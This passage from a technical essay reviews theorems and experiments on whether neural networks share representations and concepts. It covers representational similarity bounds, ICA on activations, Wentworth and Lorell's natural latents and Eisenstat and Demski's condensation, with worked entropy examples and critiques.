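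They also looked for the effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. Networks can therefore perform almost equally well without having similar representations. These two networks' predictions were not close, however, since the divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than at the start of the simulation. Two dimensions also restrict which of the ten classes can be neighbours, a restriction that a wider layer need not impose.

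Nielsen and colleagues do show that close predictions imply similar representations when closeness is measured more strictly. For each word, they scale both models' log-probabilities by how much the word's log-ratio to the reference word varies across texts, then take the standard deviation, across texts, of the difference between the models. The distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations over all words, or over all texts when the roles of texts and words are swapped. Improbable words therefore count as much as probable ones. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, which is 0 when they match perfectly, is at most 2dε.

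The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks, with a distance of about 1.55, were far above the limit. In experiments on artificial data, with 20 random seeds for each of several network widths, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, even where the bound gave no guarantee. This fits the common observation that larger networks are more alike. However, training minimises a loss to which improbable words contribute little, rather than the distance in the theorem, so any agreement about those words must have another source, such as how networks generalise from contexts where the words are likely.

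### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers mostly study the middle layers of a network, where a linear readout no longer connects the activations to the predictions. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem for such layers. Split the network into an encoder f, which computes the activations of the chosen layer, and a decoder g, which computes the output from them. Suppose that g never stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L, so that L = 0 would mean that it preserves distances exactly. If any two optimal networks have the same outputs, then their encoders agree up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

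ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the set of activations (the largest distance between any two of them) and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The two networks give the same output, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so applying the first network's decoder and then the inverse of the second's takes f(x) to f′(x). Each step distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the combined map distorts them by at most (1 + L)². By a result from geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion. The argument requires each decoder to be smooth and to give different activation vectors different outputs. It also requires the activations to fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

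These conditions are demanding. Nelson and colleagues give c ≈ 18.8 for three dimensions, and their formula gives about 2.5 for one. The result is almost uninformative if the error ε is as large as the diameter, and in three dimensions ε is smaller than the diameter only if L is under about 0.0014. The decoder would then have to preserve distances to within about 0.14%. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition on distances is hard to test, but they say that common techniques such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, push networks towards preserving distances. Even if so, I know of no reason to expect such precision in networks with hundreds of dimensions. Convexity is also doubtful, because the classes in the CIFAR-10 networks formed separate clusters, and a language model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so its activations are isolated points.

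The extension to the middle layers of language models also seems to have a gap. The theorem requires two networks to have exactly the same outputs, and Nelson and colleagues take the last layer as the output. But the last layers of two equivalent language models agree only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. Suppose two networks have decoders that pass the middle layer's activations on unchanged, but the second network's activations are twice as large in both layers and its output vectors are half as large. Both decoders preserve distances and both networks make the same predictions, yet their middle layers differ by a factor of two, which is not a rigid motion. Treating the log-ratios as the output could repair the argument, since these agree exactly, but the whole path from the middle layer to the log-ratios would then have to nearly preserve distances.

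The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They varied how much the decoders could distort distances, and discarded 11 of the 60 runs for converging poorly. In the remaining runs, the mismatch between the two networks in a pair shrank towards zero as the distortion did. But at zero distortion the networks are entirely linear, and networks that distorted distances less rebuilt the digits less accurately.

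They also compared pairs of existing networks that shared an architecture and training data. They fitted several kinds of map for the last layers of two Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, for two masked autoencoders (which fill in hidden parts of images) and for two ResNet-18 image classifiers, then measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the diameter.

| Pair of networks | Pairing up single coordinates | Rigid motion and change of scale | Linear map | Pairing up coordinates after ICA |
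|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear agreement of the language models excellent, which seems generous. The best linear map removes only about two fifths of the error that remains after pairing up single neurons, compared with about four fifths for the masked autoencoders. Measuring error relative to the diameter can also make it look small, because a few extreme activations can make the diameter much larger than a typical distance. The errors were also measured on the networks' training data, so they may be larger on new data.

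The last column gives results for a method of making individual coordinates comparable. Nelson and colleagues first rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces a linear ambiguity to a rotation. They then choose the rotation using ICA, the method for separating mixed signals. They prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map with a small error, and ICA has a clear optimum, then after this procedure they agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, again with a small error. For the masked autoencoders, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement from the best rigid motion, even though it was applied to each network separately. For Pythia it achieved only 25%, so most of the coordinates it found in one language model had no close counterpart in the other.

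If the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances, and its factors are independent and not Gaussian, the same procedure recovers those factors. A white square moving across a black image is a simple case, because a small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. On four sets of images with known factors, ICA raised an autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how well it separates the factors. The best specialised method in the comparison scored 0.59. Nelson and colleagues used the known factors to choose the settings, so these are best-case figures.

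They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, and trained classifiers to detect whether a gene had been disabled. The classifiers used one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes mattered. On batches of images the classifiers had not seen, the score for the gene MTOR (where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after rescaling and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679. Across six genes, ICA scored 0.004 to 0.025 higher than rescaling alone. The axes that ICA finds are therefore somewhat better than arbitrary ones for this purpose, though the test doesn't show whether they match the biological factors.

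### Does next-word prediction recover human concepts?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a structural claim about language models. They suppose that discrete latent concepts c, such as topic or tense, generate both the text x and the next word y. If the concepts have ℓ possible combinations c₁, …, c_ℓ, then under certain conditions

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁|x), …, log p(c_ℓ|x)] + b,

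where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text. The last layer would then be a linear function of how probable the text makes each combination of concepts. This would help to explain why linear probes and steering work for concepts that people recognise. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on simulated data and on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models are consistent with the theorem.

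Besides the diversity condition, the theorem requires that the concepts can be inferred with near certainty from the text and the next word together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may not show a speaker's intent or tone. A long context would remove much of this uncertainty, so the assumption may be acceptable as an approximation.

A further condition is that the probabilities of the concepts given a word, p(c|y), are nearly the same for all d + 1 words that satisfy the diversity condition, and that the differences vanish as the doubt about the concepts does. Liu and colleagues argue that this is plausible because each concept can produce many different words. But the matrix A is built from these differences, so for given output vectors the term that contains the concepts shrinks with them. If the probabilities of the topics are nearly the same given "goal" as given "senate",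 the ratio of the two words' probabilities hardly depends on the topic, and the last layer encodes only such ratios. Unless the error shrinks faster than the concept term, the approximation can be accurate and still contain almost no information about the concepts.

Even if the formula holds, we may not be able to recover the concepts from f(x). Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and a layer with 4,096 activations cannot store that many log-probabilities separately. It wouldn't need to if the concepts were independent given the text, because twenty log-odds would then determine all the log-probabilities. But Liu and colleagues allow the concepts to depend on each other in any way.

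The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the concepts that people use. Take "past tense" and "plural", and replace "plural" with "both past tense and plural, or neither". The new pair has the same four combinations under different names, so the list of log-probabilities is unchanged and the theorem applies equally. Ruling out the odd pair requires a condition on each concept separately, such as which parts of the data it must explain and which parts are enough to recover it.

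## When must two agents share a single concept?

A natural latent is a latent variable that explains all the dependence between the given variables and can be recovered from any one of them alone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may posit different latent variables. Suppose each agent's latent variable explains all the dependence. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, exactly when hers can also be recovered from any one of the given variables alone. One of their aims, described in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, is to relate the concepts inside a neural network to those of a human.

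Alice and Bob must divide the data into the same given variables and agree on the joint distribution of at least two of them, but they can disagree about everything else.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable mediates between other variables if they are independent of each other once its value is known. For example, a die's unknown bias mediates between its rolls, because the early rolls help predict the later ones only for someone who doesn't already know the bias.

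A latent variable is redundant if each given variable alone is enough to recover it. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals the frame's colour. A natural latent is both mediating and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The given variables are the detailed states of well-separated regions of the gas. Any one region reveals the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the state of one region tells us almost nothing more about another.

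Each condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant because anyone can recover it from anything, and a complete record of the data mediates because it leaves nothing to predict. Meeting both is much harder, because mediation requires the latent variable to contain enough information and redundancy limits how much it can contain.

Redundancy also has a weak form, which requires only that we can recover the latent variable from all the given variables but one. For 1000 rolls of a die, the die's bias approximately satisfies the weak form but fails the strong form, because a single roll provides little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition in their early posts and adopted the strong one in *Calculating natural latents via resampling*.

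### A mediating variable determines every redundant one

Let U₁ and U₂ be two given variables, V a redundant latent variable in Alice's model and W a mediating one in Bob's. We can compute V from U₁ alone and also from U₂ alone. Bob's model covers U₁, so he can compute V too and ask how uncertain it is once he knows W. The answer is that nothing remains uncertain:

H(V|W) = I(V;V|W) ≤ I(U₁;U₂|W) = 0.

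The first equality holds because a variable shares all of its entropy with itself. The inequality holds because one copy of V can be computed from U₁ and the other from U₂, and processing two variables separately cannot increase the information they share. The last equality is the definition of mediation. Put another way, if Bob knew W but was still unsure about V, he could learn V from U₁, and V would give him new information about U₂, so U₁ and U₂ would not be independent given W.

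*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of this kind, as an alternative to Wentworth and Lorell's proof with diagrams. The paper also addresses a possible objection to assigning joint probabilities to latent variables from different models. Readers who object can replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and the argument hardly changes.

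A natural latent is redundant, so every mediating variable determines it. It also mediates, so it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore both the smallest mediating variable and the largest redundant one. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in the labels of their values.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use either U₁ or U₂ as his latent variable, because U₁ and U₂ are trivially independent given either one. To guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's in both cases, Alice must choose one that is a function of U₁ and also of U₂, which makes it redundant. We still have to assume that Alice's variable mediates, since a constant is a function of anything Bob might choose but need not mediate.

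The converse also shows how weak the guarantee can be when only Alice has a natural latent. If Bob's "latent variable" is a complete recording of U₁, it determines Alice's concept, but nobody would say that Bob has that concept, because he only has the data from which to compute it, perhaps with great effort.

### How errors add up

Real latent variables meet the conditions only approximately. The mediation error ε_med is the information that U₁ and U₂ still share given W, and the redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(V|U₁) and H(V|U₂). The theorem then becomes

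H(V|W) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses two batches of 1000 flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let V record whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, except when the bias is close to one half, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about V. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem implies that the bias determines V to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so we can drop one of the redundancy errors and lower the bound to 0.058 bits, compared with a true value of about 0.04.

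The theorem also holds for weak redundancy. Once we know W, the given variables vary independently, so any one of them could change while the others stay the same. V would not change, because we can compute it from the others. By changing the given variables one at a time, we can get from any possible combination to any other without changing V, so W must determine V. In the approximate version, however, each change adds its own error, so the bound is poor for 1000 rolls of a die. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one given variable and the last 500 as another.

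### Thermometers and coins

Suppose several thermometers hang in a room whose temperature is equally likely to be any of 16 whole numbers of degrees. If each thermometer has an independent error of less than half a degree, rounding any one reading gives the exact temperature. Given the temperature, the readings differ only by their independent errors. The temperature is therefore an exact natural latent, and any agent that uses a natural latent for these readings must have a variable equivalent to it.

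Now suppose the thermometers show whole degrees and are wrong by one degree, up or down, once in a hundred readings. A single reading then leaves about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. Any variable that mediates between the readings must still determine the temperature almost completely, leaving at most about 0.18 of its 4 bits uncertain.

Single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no exact natural latent. Let U₁ and U₂ be one flip each, with the bias again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip gives little information about it, so the bias is not redundant. Any redundant variable must have the same value whether we compute it from the first flip or from the second. Two heads are possible, so heads must give the same value on either flip. Heads followed by tails is also possible, so tails must give that value too. The variable is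 therefore a constant, and a constant does not mediate, because the flips are correlated and agree two times in three.

If we tolerate an error of 0.08 bits, the constant does count as a natural latent, because the two flips share only that much information. But it is a trivial concept, since it carries no information about the flips. Longer batches share more information, about 3.9 bits for two batches of 1000 flips. The majority result in the first batch is nearly redundant, but it accounts for only about 1 of those bits, so it is far from mediating between the batches.

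*Natural Latents* gives a general criterion: an exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of U₁ always equals some function of U₂, and U₁ and U₂ are independent given that shared value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this criterion to two older measures of common information. Gács and Körner's measure is the most information that we can recover from either variable alone. Wyner's is the least information a latent variable needs to make the two variables independent given it. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and they differ for typical distributions and for all correlated Gaussian variables that don't determine each other.

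According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one percent noise is enough to break the equality. For example, two perfect records of a fair coin toss have 1 bit in common by either measure. If the second record is wrong 1% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure drops to 0, because no informative function of one record always matches a function of the other. Their mutual information is still 0.92 bits, and either record is an approximate natural latent with an error of 0.08 bits. Applying the theory in practice therefore depends on its approximate theorems and on whether the errors are small compared with the information in the concept.

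### Must a single observation reveal the latent exactly?

A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, so no number of flips reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also study "stochastic" natural latents, for which redundancy means only that U₂ adds no information about the latent variable once we know U₁. They call the stricter kind, which we can recover from each given variable, "deterministic".

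A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of latent with a bathroom mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Suppose that both change at the same threshold temperature. Then the temperature explains why they are correlated. Each shows only which side of the threshold the temperature is on, so somebody who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, and the side of the threshold is a deterministic one.

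Deterministic natural latents give a better guarantee of agreement than stochastic ones. Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to a stochastic natural latent, and the latent would still satisfy the conditions. Bob's model could never determine that result, even though it gives Alice no information about the data.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. They published a proof in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. He proved that, for any distribution over two variables, the total error of the best deterministic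 latent is at most 1771 times that of any stochastic one. Commenters later lowered the factor to 96 and reported that no factor below about 1.95 can work.

The theorem settles the question in principle, but the coin example shows how loose its factor of 96 is. Seeing the second batch of flips halves the variance of our estimate of the bias, which gives half a bit of information about it, however long the batches are. The same is true with the batches exchanged, so the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. For batches of 1000 flips this bound is trivial, because the batches share only 3.9 bits of information and even a constant latent has an error no larger than that. Rounding the estimate from the first batch to about 20 suitably spaced values gives a total error of roughly 1.2 bits. Coarser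 rounding would make the value easier to recover from the second batch, but would leave more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

### When the agents' predictions differ

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the given variables. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that its conclusion can fail badly without this assumption.

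Let U₁ be a random message of 1 million bits and U₂ the output of the channel that carries it. If the channel works, U₂ is a perfect copy of U₁, and if it is broken, U₂ is unrelated random bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to its being broken. Bob is equally sure that it is broken. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent. For Bob, the message and the output are practically independent, so a constant is a natural latent. Each latent variable meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit under the predictions of the agent who uses it. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent variable contains 1 million bits and Bob's contains none.

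The proof fails because it requires all the errors to be small under one distribution. Under Bob's predictions, the output contains almost no information about the message, so the redundancy error of Alice's latent variable is nearly 1 million bits.

Several commenters doubted that this is a defect. One compared it to an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, where the result may take few bits to state but researchers who accept it would rightly reorganise their concepts. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate and find a latent variable for each, instead of one for the mixture. These replies seem right about the example. Fifty bits is little compared with a million, but it means that a single transmission would typically favour one agent's model over the other's by odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, so Alice and Bob do not hold similar views.

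Smaller disagreements can still matter. Suppose Bob instead gives the channel a one in a thousand chance of being broken. His predictions and Alice's then diverge by less than 0.04 bits in either direction, but the message has a redundancy error of about 1000 bits under his predictions. This error is only a thousandth of the message's length, so the two agents still have nearly the same concept. But a bound on the divergence alone does not limit the error to a fixed number of bits.

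Wentworth and Lorell consider using another measure of closeness, but they are reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits well with information theory and thermodynamics. They also consider assuming that both agents look for latent variables that are natural under one true distribution of the environment. A third option is to construct the latent variable by resampling, which draws a new value for each given variable from its distribution conditional on the others. In the channel example, the resampled latent variables still differ by about 1 million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound grows with the number of given variables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it "mediocre".

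*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves a related result for latent variables that remain natural when the weights of a mixture change. Such a variable is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The motivating question was why the redness of a marker and the redness of a car are the same property.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which latent variables minds actually use, which the theorem leaves open. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures arrive at approximately the same ones.

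*Natural Latents* offers two informal reasons to expect this. A system with limited capacity to carry information from one part of the data to another should tend to represent the smallest mediating variable, since anything larger wastes space. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track information that many inputs contain. Both reasons favour a natural latent if one exists. Limited capacity may matter more, because it gives Bob a reason not to use the raw data as his latent variable.

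As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings beforehand. They also cite successes in merging neural networks and findings of human-like concepts inside them. These findings are evidence that concepts converge, but not that the shared concepts mediate or are redundant. Children also have similar brains, so their agreement is weak evidence that very different architectures would agree.

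Some familiar concepts do not easily meet the conditions. A commenter on an earlier post about the mathematics of natural latents cites average differences between the sexes, which nobody can infer from meeting one woman and one man. As with the coin, we can use large groups as the variables, and each group may then reveal the average difference quite precisely. But this makes the concept about groups, and two agents are certain to share it only if both treat groups as the things to be explained.

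A natural latent also combines everything the given variables have in common. In the sentence about the barking dogs, a natural latent for "dogs" and "bark" would have to contain both the topic and the plural number. The theorem gives no way to separate topic from number without using the other words, most of which share only the topic. Condensation uses many latent variables of different scope at once. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement of natural latents is a special case of condensation's agreement theorem.

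## How does condensation score the organisation of concepts?

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* describes condensation as a theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. Condensation scores each way of organising them by how much someone has to read to answer questions about the data. For example, it keeps the topic of a sentence and whether its subject is plural in separate latent variables, because they are relevant to different words.

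Earlier theories of information concern how short a description of everything can be. In *Condensation*, Demski gives the example of a diary of the birds that visit a feeder. If most visitors are starlings, the diarist can save ink by naming the species only when the bird is not a starling. More elaborate codes save more, but the shortest ones combine all the entries into a single string of bits, which a reader usually has to decode in full before using any of it. That is fine for reading the whole diary but inconvenient for looking up one visit.

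Demski explains the alternative with an information desk. Each guest asks one or more questions from a known list, all at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags include any of the guest's questions. The score is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, and lower is better. Shelf space and the clerk's effort in working out the answers don't count.

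Suppose that some guests ask about fluid mechanics and others about population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk must fetch that chapter twice for a guest who asks about both subjects. If a single notebook covers everything, the clerk must fetch the material on population dynamics even for a guest who asks only about fluid mechanics. The clerk fetches the least material when differential equations have a separate notebook with both tags. *Condensation and relevance* compares the tags to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find out which books to fetch.

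### The simple score and the conditioned score

In the mathematical version, the questions are the given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, the notebooks are latent variables, and the tags on a notebook are its scope. Each non-empty set A of given variables has one latent variable Y_A with scope A. Three given variables allow seven scopes and twenty allow more than a million, but most of the latent variables are normally constants, which contain no information. The only requirement is that the latent variables whose scopes include Xᵢ together determine Xᵢ.

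A query B is a set of given variables that somebody asks about. To answer it, we read every latent variable whose scope overlaps B. The simple score adds up their entropies:

simple score of B = Σ H(Y_A), over all A that overlap B.

This assumes that each notebook must make sense on its own. But if a narrow notebook's tags are all on a wider one too, the clerk never fetches the narrow one without the wider one. The narrow notebook can therefore use abbreviations that the wider one explains. The conditioned score takes this into account:

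conditioned score of B = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C with C strictly containing A), over the same sets A.

For example, suppose a fair coin picks the topic of a text, animals or tools, and each word is then drawn with equal probability from two animal words or from four tool words. One latent variable is the topic, and each word has another that gives its number on the topic's list. The number has an entropy of 1.81 bits on its own, but an average of 1.5 bits given the topic, since no animal word is numbered 3 or 4. Adding 1 bit for the topic gives a single word a simple score of 2.81 bits and a conditioned score of 2.5 bits, which equals the word's entropy. Renumbering the words would not make the two scores equal, because a number with two possible values under one topic and four under the other depends on the topic.

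The conditioned score is at least H(X_B), the entropy of the answer. The latent variables we read determine the answer, so their joint entropy is at least H(X_B). If we order the variables from widest scope to narrowest, their joint entropy is the sum of each variable's entropy given all the earlier ones. The conditioned score instead sums each variable's entropy given only the variables whose scope contains its own, all of which come earlier in the order. Conditioning on fewer variables never lowers entropy, so the conditioned score is at least the joint entropy. The simple score doesn't condition on any other variables, so it is at least as high as the conditioned score.

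A latent variable model is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals H(X_B) for every query B. If its simple score also equals H(X_B) for every B, Eisenstat calls the condensation simply-perfect. The topic model with two animals and four tools is perfect but not simply-perfect.

The same argument shows where any excess over H(X_B) comes from. Part of it is information that we read but the answer doesn't reveal, as when the notebook on fluid mechanics also contains population dynamics. The rest is information that we read more than once, such as the duplicate chapter on differential equations.

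### Three words and a topic

We can check every query in a smaller example. A fair coin again picks a topic, animals or tools. A separate fair coin then picks each of three words, which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The three words together have an entropy of 4 bits, 1 for the topic and 1 for each choice of word. A single word has an entropy of 2 bits, since it reveals both the topic and the choice. Two words have 3 bits because they share the topic.

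The table compares the conditioned scores of four models. The first stores each word separately, in 2 bits. The second has a latent topic variable with scope {1, 2, 3} and a variable for each choice. The third gives the topic variable the scope {2, 3}, so the variable for the first word must contain the whole word, topic included. The last puts all 4 bits into one variable with scope {1, 2, 3}.

| Words in the query | Entropy of the answer | Each word separate | Topic at {1, 2, 3} | Topic at {2, 3} | One variable for everything |
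|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the second model is a perfect condensation. The third contains the same topic but gives it the wrong scope, so it uses 1 extra bit whenever a query combines the first word with another. A scope that is too wide also adds bits. If we moved the choice of the first word into the variable with scope {1, 2, 3}, a query about the second word alone would require 3 bits instead of 2. A concept in this theory therefore includes its scope as well as its information.

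The score also penalises information that is not in the data. Eisenstat's definition allows latent variables that the given variables do not determine, which Demski sees as a way for a model to introduce new concepts instead of rearranging old ones. But if we add the result of a private coin toss to the topic variable, every query takes 1 more bit and the condensation is no longer perfect. Perfect condensation is a stricter condition in this respect than being a stochastic natural latent, since a stochastic natural latent remains one when such a coin toss is added.

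The second model is the best, or equal best, for every query, so we can choose it without knowing which queries are common. The choice between the first and last models does depend on which queries are common. Storing the words separately scores better if guests mostly ask about one word, and using a single variable scores better if they mostly ask about all three. In general, if no perfect condensation exists, the best organisation may depend on how often people ask each set of questions.

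### A good predictor can be badly organised

All four models in the table produce the same distribution over words, so a test of predictive accuracy would score them equally. Total length doesn't identify the best model either, because the second and last both store everything in 4 bits. They differ only in how many bits must be read to answer a smaller question.

Conversely, a model can score perfectly even if its predictions are wrong, because the scores use the entropies of the model's own distribution. Suppose somebody wrongly believes that each of the three words is drawn independently from all four possibilities. Under that belief, two words together have an entropy of 4 bits, so storing the words separately is a perfect condensation. Condensation assesses how a model organises its beliefs about the data, and we have to check separately whether those beliefs are correct.

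The 36 points on a plane, with their four clusters in two groups, show the same contrast on a larger scale. To calculate scores, suppose that each cluster has nine points and that we know in advance which points belong to it. Let the position of a group take 6 bits, the position of a cluster within its group 4 bits, and the position of a point within its cluster 3 bits. All the clusters have the same one of three equally likely shapes, which adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Suppose also that any single point reveals the positions of its cluster and group exactly, and that the nine points of a cluster together reveal the shape. The whole picture then has an entropy of

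2 × 6 + 4 × 4 + 1.6 + 36 × 3 = 137.6 bits.

The autoregressive model, which generates the points one at a time, scores perfectly on the query for the whole picture. Each point needs only enough bits to resolve what the earlier points leave uncertain, and these add up to 137.6 bits. The model also scores perfectly on queries for the first point or the first ten. But the last point depends on all 35 points before it, so a query for the last point has to read all 137.6 bits, even though the entropy of a single point is only 13 to 14.6 bits, depending on how much it reveals about the shape.

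The model that starts from one long random vector has a single latent variable whose scope is the whole picture. Every query therefore takes at least 137.6 bits to answer, even one about the first point alone.

In the hierarchical model, which keeps groups, clusters, shape and points in separate variables, a query about one point requires 6 + 4 + 1.6 + 3 = 14.6 bits, regardless of the point's place in the order. This exceeds the point's entropy by the uncertainty about the shape that remains after seeing the point, at most 1.6 bits. A query about all nine points of a cluster requires 38.6 bits, exactly their entropy, and the whole picture requires 137.6 bits. If the clusters had fuzzy edges, a single point would also leave some doubt about the position of its cluster, and the excess on small queries would be slightly larger.

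Language models are autoregressive too. Their training loss, measured in bits, is the average length of a text encoded with the model's predictions. The loss therefore corresponds to the query for the whole text, and training doesn't directly reward making other queries answerable from few bits. *Condensation and relevance* notes that neural networks often spread meaning redundantly across a vector of activations, and contrasts this with arrangements where a reader can go straight to the relevant place, like the date of birth on an identity card. Networks may well develop such places if that helps them predict, but a low loss doesn't show that they have.

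### From entropies to actual strings

Entropy is a convenient substitute for the length of a notebook, but it doesn't count everything. Facts that never vary have zero entropy, so a model can rely on any amount of background knowledge without a penalty to its score. For example, Demski points out that the bias of a coin belongs in a latent variable only if it is unknown. A model that needs a thousand pages of fixed rules to interpret its latent variables can therefore score as well as one that needs a single page.

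*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a version that does count the rules. A main program has access to a list of other strings and outputs each observation with its location, such as the colour and coordinates of a pixel. To score a query, we add up the lengths of the strings that the program needs for that query. A program could store information about the strings' positions in their lengths, by making certain strings one bit longer than the others. The proposal therefore counts the record of the lengths as part of the main program.

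In one example from these notes, the data is an image of two red squares on a black background. A good model would have a string for "red square" in general and one for each particular square. Describing all the pixels of one square requires the main program, the general string and that square's own string, which together are close to the shortest possible description. But describing a single red pixel requires the same three strings, which is a long description for one colour at one location. Shared concepts are therefore efficient here only for queries that cover enough of the image to need them.

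Very small latent variables cause a different problem. For example, a list might contain 1000 bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.7. Each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so a good code needs about 881 bits for the whole list. The natural model has one string for the 70% rule and one for each bit. But no string can be shorter than one bit, so the separate strings take up 1000 bits and the rule saves nothing. If we store the bits in pairs instead, the best code uses an average of 1.81 bits per pair, and the total falls to about 905 bits. But answering a query about one bit then takes 1.81 bits on average, roughly twice that bit's entropy.

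According to the notes, Eisenstat may have an unpublished solution. The main program would assign a probability p to each string, and a string would count as log₂ (1/p) bits whatever its length. A 1 would then count as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74 bits, or 0.88 bits on average, as in the version with entropies. This is tidier but, according to the notes, makes the best programs harder to find by hand. The change also matters little for most useful concepts, which contain much more than one bit.

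### Is the retrieval rule reasonable?

Using a separate notebook for each question is perfect only if the given variables are independent, because then they share no information. One commenter on *Condensation* objected that separate notebooks are always perfect, but the first model in the table, which uses them, needs 4 bits to answer two questions whose answers have an entropy of only 3 bits.

Writing a notebook for every possible combination of questions doesn't help either. With three words there would be seven notebooks, and a guest who asked only about the first word would receive all four tagged with it. The notebook about all three words by itself contributes 4 bits to the conditioned score, twice what the guest needs.

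The objection does show that the benefit of a notebook on the topic depends on questions arriving together. If every guest asked about just one word, separate notebooks would take 2 bits each time and a notebook on the topic would not help. The assumption is reasonable, since people who want to know one thing about a situation usually want to know others too. But the theory also requires a good score on every combination of questions, including those that nobody would ever ask.

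Demski himself finds the retrieval rule artificial and hard to justify except by its results. He points out that two questions can always be treated as one longer question. The notebook the clerk always fetches could also contain instructions for choosing the others, which would make the tags unnecessary. But if the clerk can go straight to a notebook written for exactly the guest's set of questions, that arrangement always requires the least reading, and the theory becomes trivial. For the three words, the seven notebooks would contain 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 = 19 bits, compared with 4 bits in the perfect condensation. With ten words on one topic, the totals would be 6,143 and 11 bits.

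Demski therefore suggests scoring storage as well as retrieval. If only storage mattered, it would be best to compress everything together, and if only retrieval mattered, it would be best to compress each answer separately. He hopes that a theory of abstraction similar to condensation would emerge between these extremes.

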